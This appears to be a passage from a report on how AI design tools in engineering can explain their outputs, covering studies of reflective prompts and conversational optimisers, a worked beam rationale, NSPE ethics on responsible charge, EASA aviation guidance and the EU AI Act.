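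Miller argues that cognitive forcing only delays the tool's recommendation, and the tool still explains only that recommendation. Experts who decide before seeing the AI's advice may also hold on to their first answer. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who decided first made less use of AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate.

For a beam, an engineer could write down her own estimate before she sees the tool's. If she expects stress to set the size at about 40 mm, and the tool returns 58.1 mm, set by deflection, she knows to re-examine her belief that stress sets the size. For a thrust chamber, she couldn't produce her own design in a few minutes, but she could list the loads it must withstand and predict which limit will be hardest to meet. A load on her list but not on the tool's would be worth investigating.

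### Questions that prompt reflection

A tool can also ask the engineer questions and leave her to find the answers. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 people trained in mechanical engineering in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*. (Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking.) Each person used the generative design feature of Autodesk's Fusion 360 to design a light, strong bracket for a ship's engine. They knew the software but had never used this feature.

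Fifteen of them had help from a voice assistant that they believed was an AI. In fact, a person listened in, watched the screen and typed what the assistant said. One version only asked questions. A second encouraged planning and sketching and made suggestions. In the third, experts from Autodesk helped in whatever way they liked, short of telling the designer what to do. The researchers gave each bracket one point for each of five requirements, such as strength and room around the bolts:

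| Support | Average score out of 5 | Passed the structural analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Experts' own methods | 3.4 | 4 of 5 |
| None | 1.0 | 0 of 5 |

The groups are too small to rank the three kinds of support, but the gap between some support and none is large. The most useful questions prompted designers to picture the real bracket in use. When the assistant asked how the bolt clearances would affect servicing, one designer realised there was no room for a socket wrench. Another had put the loads on the wrong side of the part and noticed only when the assistant asked why the software might have produced such shapes.

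These errors were in the problem the designers had given the software. The optimiser had correctly solved the wrong problem, so even an accurate explanation of its output might not have revealed them.

Questions also did harm. One designer had set up the loads correctly but changed them for the worse when the assistant asked what would happen if they were wrong. Another had made a mistake, and explaining the reasoning behind it made the designer more convinced it was right. On average, only 6 of the question-only assistant's 24 or so messages per session led the designer to consider something new.

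An important limitation is that the human operators knew the common mistakes in this task and looked out for them, so a question was often a hint that something was wrong. The experiment shows that a well-informed observer can help a great deal by asking questions, but a language model would first have to notice the mistake. If it asked about everything equally, engineers might learn to ignore it, and if it asked only when it suspected an error, its false alarms could lead them to change correct work.

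### Talking to an optimiser

*Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (Niwa, Koyama and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that designers can discuss the search with while it is running. An optimiser proposes eight designs to test next. A language model receives the eight designs, their predicted performance, the results so far, and a request from the designer, such as "prioritise speed over accuracy". It picks one design and gives a reason. The designer can test that design, change it or make another request.

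In the first study, 18 people with experience in interface design or software adjusted three web applications. Each application had five settings, such as the density of advertisements, and two goals, such as revenue and user ratings. The study used formulas instead of real user tests. Each participant worked once by hand, once with the optimiser in charge, and once with the conversational tool.

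When the optimiser was in charge, it found significantly better sets of designs than the conversational tool, whose results were not significantly better than those of people working by hand. But people felt more in control with the conversational tool than when the optimiser was in charge, and 12 of the 18 liked the conversational tool best. The tool's weaker performance makes sense, because the language model chose the design that best fitted the request, which was not always the one the optimiser predicted would be most useful.

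In the second study, 12 other people compared the tool with one in which they marked regions of the design space for the optimiser to avoid. The conversational tool took less mental effort and produced results of similar quality, but gave people less sense of control. Niwa and colleagues expected its explanations to increase trust, but found no significant increase.

Even so, some participants found the explanations reassuring. One said, "It reassured me that the AI's thinking aligns with mine." That agreement was little reason for reassurance, because the model's task was to choose the design that best matched the participant's request. Similarly, a tool that recommends steel after an engineer mentions it is not giving an independent opinion. The model's reason could also explain at most why it had picked one design from eight, since the optimiser had calculated those eight without the model.

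The studies also did not test whether the model's stated reasons were faithful to how it chose. The researchers alternately asked the model to improve each of the two goals, and the results moved in the requested direction, but this shows only that the model responded to requests. The model sometimes wrote that a prediction was reliable because its variance was small. The researchers warn that such inconsistent statements about uncertainty could make designers overconfident.

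An explanation that contradicted the designer could be more useful. One participant wanted better user ratings and was surprised to read that the suggested design would increase advertising. The explanation drew attention to the participant's assumption about how much advertising hurts ratings, and the test results showed that the extra advertising hurt them less than the participant had assumed.

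Tests could also have given participants a sounder reason for confidence. The optimiser predicted each design's performance before the test measured it, so the tool could have shown both figures side by side. A designer who saw that the last ten predictions were close would have good reason to trust the next one, at least for similar designs.

### A complete rationale for the beam

The rationale below combines these formats by linking a feature to a specification and evidence, as in FSE, and adding the alternatives that FSE leaves out. The engineer has changed the tool's recommendation from 58.14 mm to the 60 mm stock size because a 58.14 mm bar would leave no margin on the deflection limit and have an even chance of exceeding it.

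| Line | Rationale | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Carry 1,000 N at the tip of a 1 m cantilever. The tip may sink by at most 5 mm, and stress may reach at most 100 MPa. Solid square bar, as light as possible in stock sizes. | Compare it with the client's specification. Ask whether low mass is really the goal, since the specification doesn't say so. |
| Choice | Aluminium, 60 mm side, 9.72 kg. | Multiply volume by density: 0.06 × 0.06 × 1 × 2,700. Measure and weigh the bar on delivery. |
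| Deciding constraint | Deflection. The tip sinks by 4.4 mm, and stress is only 28 MPa. The next stock size down, 55 mm, would sink by 6.2 mm. | Calculate deflection as 4*FL*³/(*Ea*⁴) and stress as 6*FL*/*a*³. |
| Rejected alternatives | Aluminium, 58.14 mm: 0.59 kg lighter, but no margin. Steel: at least 15.3 kg. | Repeat the calculations with each size and material. |
| Not examined | Hollow tubes and other metals. | Ask a colleague who hasn't seen this design what else could work. |
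| Uncertainty | About a 0.5% chance of exceeding 5 mm under exactly 1,000 N, from scatter of 3% in stiffness, 1% in the side and 0.5% in length. | Compare the scatter with the supplier's certificates and the workshop's measurements, then recalculate. |
| Assumptions | 1,000 N is the heaviest load, and people apply it gently. The wall doesn't give. The bar's own weight doesn't count. | Ask the client about the load and inspect the wall. Calculate the effect of the bar's weight. |
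| Evidence | Textbook formulas, worked by hand. Nobody has tested a bar yet. | Hang 102 kg from the tip and measure how far it sinks. |
| What would change the answer | A load above about 1,130 N, a slot narrower than 60 mm, or a client who wants the cheapest bar. | Put the new load or size into the formulas, or get prices for both metals. |
| How the tool reached its answer | It searched for the lightest aluminium or steel bar and returned 58.14 mm. The engineer changed this to 60 mm. | Read the optimiser's log, or change the densities and run it again. |

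Only the last line is a model explanation, so the calculations for the 60 mm bar would still be right if that line were wrong.

Some lines depend on others, so a change to one can make another wrong. If the load varies by 10% around 1,000 N instead of never exceeding it, the chance of exceeding the 5 mm limit rises from 0.5% to 12%. The bar's own weight, about 95 N spread along its length, would make the tip sink another 0.16 mm. The specification says to ignore this, but if it counts towards the 5 mm, the chance under exactly 1,000 N rises to about 3%.

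The line about what nobody examined could lead to the largest saving, because the hollow tube described earlier weighs about a third as much as the chosen bar. Before ordering the metal, the engineer should ask the client why the bar has to be solid.

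## What do law, certification and professional duty require?

The engineer who approves a design is responsible for it, even if an AI system proposed it. Professional ethics in the United States require her to understand the design before she seals it. European aviation guidance describes what an explanation should contain and who should receive it, but is not yet binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest rules don't apply to most design tools.

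### Responsible charge

American states license engineers, and an engineer's seal on a drawing means she takes professional responsibility for it. She may seal only work she did or directed, a standard called *responsible charge*. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, defines it as active engagement from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings is not enough if she had no part in developing them.

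*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2), an opinion from NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, applies this standard to AI. A client hired an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired, so Engineer A used AI software to draft the report and a new AI drafting tool, which Engineer A had never used, to draw up the plans.

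Engineer A checked the report carefully, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client was satisfied with the report, apart from some minor edits, but said it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

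The board did not object to the use of AI for either job. It found the report partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent in the subject and had reviewed the text thoroughly. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's information without permission and had not cited the technical sources. The board found it unethical that Engineer A had sealed the plans without maintaining responsible charge.

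The board compared an AI tool to an engineering intern. Engineer A should have set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenged the output, understood it, and accepted it only when it met professional standards. None of these steps requires knowing how the software works internally, so the duty is to have a justification for the design, not a model explanation.

Checking a tool's answer may not be enough to put an engineer in responsible charge. Suppose a client's specification goes straight into the beam tool, and the engineer sees only "aluminium, 58.1 mm side". She can recalculate the deflection correctly and still not meet the definition, because she only reviewed a finished design. If she questioned the 5 mm limit, asked about steel and changed the size to 60 mm, she clearly took part in the design. The definition is harder to apply to an optimiser that shapes a whole bracket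 in an hour, since the engineer can contribute little between writing the specification and reviewing the result.

The board's older opinions show that its main concern is competence. In a 1990 case it allowed engineers to seal documents produced with computer-aided drafting. In a 1998 case, an engineer bought a design CD-ROM after an advertisement promised that someone who had never designed a highway could click on "Highways". The board condemned the engineer for then offering to design facilities without any experience of them.

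The 2024 opinion is less convincing on two points. The board wrote in its discussion that AI shaped the documents enough to warrant telling the client, but it concluded that Engineer A had no duty to do so unless the contract required it. A firm can avoid the question by putting disclosure in its contracts. The board also treated uploading data to an open-source AI tool as nearly the same as publishing it. Open-source software doesn't publish what people type into it, and an engineer can run it on her own computer. But the concern is reasonable for any online service that keeps or shares its users' data.

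State boards enforce the licensing rules, but ethics opinions are not law. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors describes AI software as a tool and advises that neither the state's engineering law nor the board's rules directly ban it.

### Explanations for certifiers and for pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on explanations. In the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. The information also has to come at the right time and in the right amount of detail, and both depend on the reader:

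| | Developers, certifiers and accident investigators | End users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find errors and bias, and support certification and investigations | Anticipate the system's behaviour and judge its decisions |
| Subject | The whole model or a single output | A single output |
| Detail | Very detailed, including the model's inner workings | Enough for the task, the user's expertise and the time available |
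| Timing | During development and after operation | Before, during or after a decision, and on request |

For the first group, the company seeking approval should list everyone who needs explanations, establish what each person needs, and document the methods for providing it. The system should also provide a confidence level with each output and monitor whether its inputs stay within the range for which the company has established its performance. Under that rule, the surrogate described earlier, trained only on bars between 57 and 59 mm thick, would have to display a warning if an engineer asked about a 50 mm bar.

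Under EASA's test, an explanation is relevant to end users only if they can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. A good explanation might include the system's goal, the data it used, the circumstances it took into account and any trade-off between safety, cost and operational needs. For example, if a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, the crew should know before it does, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may have to wait until afterwards.

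EASA's suggestion to adjust the detail of an explanation to the user's trust in the system could encourage overreliance. EASA reasons that people who trust the system may accept a shorter explanation, but a pilot who trusts a faulty system too much would then receive the least information to help them notice the fault.

The need for explanations also depends on how much authority the system has. The agency sorts AI applications into three levels. At Level 1 the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2 it can act under that person's oversight, and at Level 3 it has full authority, with remote monitoring at most. End users need special explanations once the system helps someone choose an action, for example by recommending an airport for a diversion. At Levels 1 and 2, the agency considers accountability unchanged from current practice.

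A design engineer partly fits both columns of the table. Like a pilot, she receives a recommendation and has to decide whether to follow it. But she usually has hours rather than seconds, and she may need to examine the model as closely as a certifier would, so guidance written for a cockpit would be too limited for her.

### AI tools in aircraft design

The Concept Paper covers surrogate models, which aircraft engineers use to represent structures and propulsion systems. EASA describes a surrogate as "another step away from reality". A company that uses one should record how accurate the original simulation is, and identify, document and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds.

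The beam example shows why both records matter. Suppose a surrogate predicts that the tip will sink by 4.6 mm, and that it can underestimate the simulation by up to 4%. The simulation would give at most 4.78 mm, so the design seems to meet the 5 mm limit. But if the simulation can itself underestimate real beams by up to 5%, the tip could sink by 5.02 mm. An engineer who compared the surrogate only with the simulation would miss that the beam could exceed the limit.

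How much this matters depends on how engineers use the surrogate. If they use it only to search for a design and then run the full simulation on the result, the evidence comes from the simulation. If the surrogate replaces the simulation, its accuracy becomes part of the safety argument.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes a similar principle for AI tools in general. Under this proposal, a tool may not need *qualification*, a formal demonstration that people can rely on it, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. An organisation that relies on the outputs in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

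This gives a firm a choice between checking every answer and proving that the tool is dependable. The word "independently" matters because a check that relies on the tool's own figures can miss the tool's mistakes, as happened with the Sleipner platform.

An AI tool's explanation can save the firm time by helping an engineer verify a design faster, and the tool may still not need qualification. But if she reads the explanation and skips the verification, the firm is relying on the tool, and the case for qualifying it becomes stronger.

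### The status of the aviation rules

The Concept Paper is guidance, and EASA is still writing the rules that will follow it. The timetable so far is:

- March 2024: the agency published the second issue of the Concept Paper.
- 10 November 2025: it published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07.
- March 2026: public comments on those rules closed.
- 3 June 2026: it published a proposed third issue of the Concept Paper. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on this issue, which adds Level 3 systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning.

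AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments on the proposed rules. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Under the 2024 guidance, the agency will at first not accept machine learning in components at the two highest levels of aviation's scale for how serious a failure would be. The agency also explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems may not keep learning while in operation. This restriction also helps with explanations, because an account of how a model behaves could become wrong if the model changed after approval.

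Work on design tools is separate. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, lists trustworthy AI tools as a strand of work alongside the rules and the Concept Paper. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical software, lists an aviation industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, planned for the end of 2026, and a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

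### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its main duties on explanation cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. Three articles matter most here:

- *Article 13 (transparency)*: the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.
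- *Article 14 (human oversight)*: the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it.
- *Article 86 (right to explanation)*: a person whom a decision significantly affects can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

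Article 86 of the EU AI Act would rarely help an engineer who wants to know why an AI tool recommended aluminium. It gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that affect them in matters such as jobs or credit, and it excludes AI in critical infrastructure, the category closest to engineering.

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under certain EU laws, or because its use appears on a list in the Act. For engineering, this works out roughly as follows:

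| Use of AI | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Proposing the size of a beam for a building | Normally no |
| Generating a bracket that an engineer then analyses | Normally no |
| Controlling a safety device in a lift | Yes, if the device needs outside assessment |
| Acting as a safety component in running road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Yes |
| Acting as a safety component in a certified aircraft | Yes, but the detailed requirements come through aviation law |
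| Rating engineers' performance at work | Yes |

The first two answers follow from the definition of a safety component, which must be part of a product or system. A beam contains no AI, even if an AI system set its dimensions. The answer could change if the software stayed in use after the design was finished, for example to adjust the pressure limits of a working boiler. The table is a general reading of the Act, and a borderline product would need legal advice.

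Articles 13 and 14 would usually not apply to a faulty design tool, even though it could put the same mistake into thousands of brackets. The law instead relies on the rules for the finished product and on the engineer who approves it. That is reasonable if she can verify the design, but the Act doesn't require the tool's developer to give her what she needs to do so.

The EU AI Act's deadlines are less settled than the duties it imposes. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most requirements on high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. Many guides give only the original dates, so a firm should take its deadlines from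 the current consolidated text of the Act.

In aviation, the Act applies through EASA. EASA's proposed rules respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA intends them to support AI first in the areas identified in Article 108.

### How regulated firms cope with unexplained outputs

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers from industries such as aerospace, cars, medical devices and energy for *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*. All ten worked on software requirements, the written statements of what a system must do. They had used AI tools to turn these statements into diagrams of how a system's parts interact, and three had since stopped using the tools.

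The tools could draft a diagram within minutes, but nine of the ten engineers complained that the outputs were not transparent. In every industry, the teams had to check the diagrams by hand, comparing them with the original requirements, holding review meetings and logging recurring errors. Some organisations added a formal phase to their project plans just for validating the tools' output. One telecoms engineer said that checking extended a design phase from the planned two weeks to nearly six. Another participant said the team spent longer checking diagrams than it would have spent drawing them.

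The errors could be dangerous. One tool left out a pause that the requirements clearly stated. Another omitted interactions between a car's brakes and its central controller. For a medical device, a tool assumed a default delay before an alert, and the engineer pointed out that every second counts in such software. One participant's team didn't show AI-generated diagrams to outside stakeholders, because it couldn't explain them.

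Shah and colleagues attribute the extra work to the lack of explanations, but some of it clearly came from the tools' mistakes. One tool mistook a "load balancer" in a power grid for the computer-network device of the same name. An explanation might have exposed that mistake sooner, but the team would still have had to redraw the diagram. Regulated firms would have to check even a correct diagram. The six-week figure is one person's recollection, and it is compared with a plan rather than with the time the work takes by hand.

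The participants considered automatic source tracing the most important improvement. It would let an engineer click on any component in a diagram and see the requirement behind it. One participant expected this to save days or even weeks. The participants also wanted reasons in their industry's terms, checks against its safety standards, a history of changes, and immediate updates when they altered a requirement.

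Clicking on components would not have revealed the missing pause, because the diagram had no component for it. To find an omission, the engineer has to check each requirement for a matching part in the diagram. Several participants already did this by hand with a *traceability matrix*, a table that links each requirement to the parts of the design that meet it. For the beam, a tool could produce a table with one row for deflection and one for stress. An empty row would show that the tool had not accounted for that limit.

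The interviewees were ten volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, so their answers can't establish how common these problems are. In *Explainability and compliance in AI tools for design artifact generation*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2026) followed the interviews with a survey of practitioners across several domains.

People in other roles may want different things. In *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025) asked 15 professionals at a large aerospace company to sort 15 features of a planning and scheduling tool by whether each would make the tool easier to understand. Participants gave the highest priority to transparent algorithms, followed by a clear interface and a record of the reasons for decisions. They also valued feedback on their input, as well as error messages with guidance, and consistently saw technical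 jargon as a hindrance.

Both studies recorded preferences but did not test whether the features helped people catch errors. In the food experiment described earlier, how much people liked a version of the tool poorly predicted how well they did with it. An error message about an impossible load could prevent a bad design without explaining the algorithm, so the features people most want may not be the most useful.

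### Understanding or paperwork?

A regulator can check that a document exists much more easily than that anyone understood it. A provider might satisfy much of Article 13 with a good manual that nobody reads. Article 14 comes closer to requiring understanding, but it mainly governs how the provider designs the system, and a well-designed override doesn't help if the engineer doesn't notice that she should use it.

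Required explanations could make reviews worse. Shah's participants wanted tools to produce compliance reports that link each output to the relevant standard. If a tool applies a requirement incorrectly, its own report may list the faulty design as compliant. A reviewer with forty such reports to sign could find them more reassuring than a diagram with no explanation, which more obviously needs checking.

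Paperwork has some value even if nobody learns from it at the time. One of Shah's participants recorded every problem and its solution for audits, and used the record to improve the firm's guidelines. EASA wants systems to record what they received and what they recommended because accident investigators need that data, though recording it may do nothing to prevent the accident.

The agency's relevance test is the most promising basis for a requirement, because a firm can measure whether an explanation passes it. The firm could add recommendations with known faults to an engineer's normal reviews and count how many she catches with and without the explanation, removing any she misses before anyone builds them. It would also need to count the good designs she rejects.

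A small sample would give only a rough estimate, as it would when checking a tool's stated confidence. Reviewers who catch 9 faults out of 10 could have a true detection rate from about 56% to nearly 100%. A small firm might take years to collect enough results, so an industry body or the tool's developer may be better placed to run the test.
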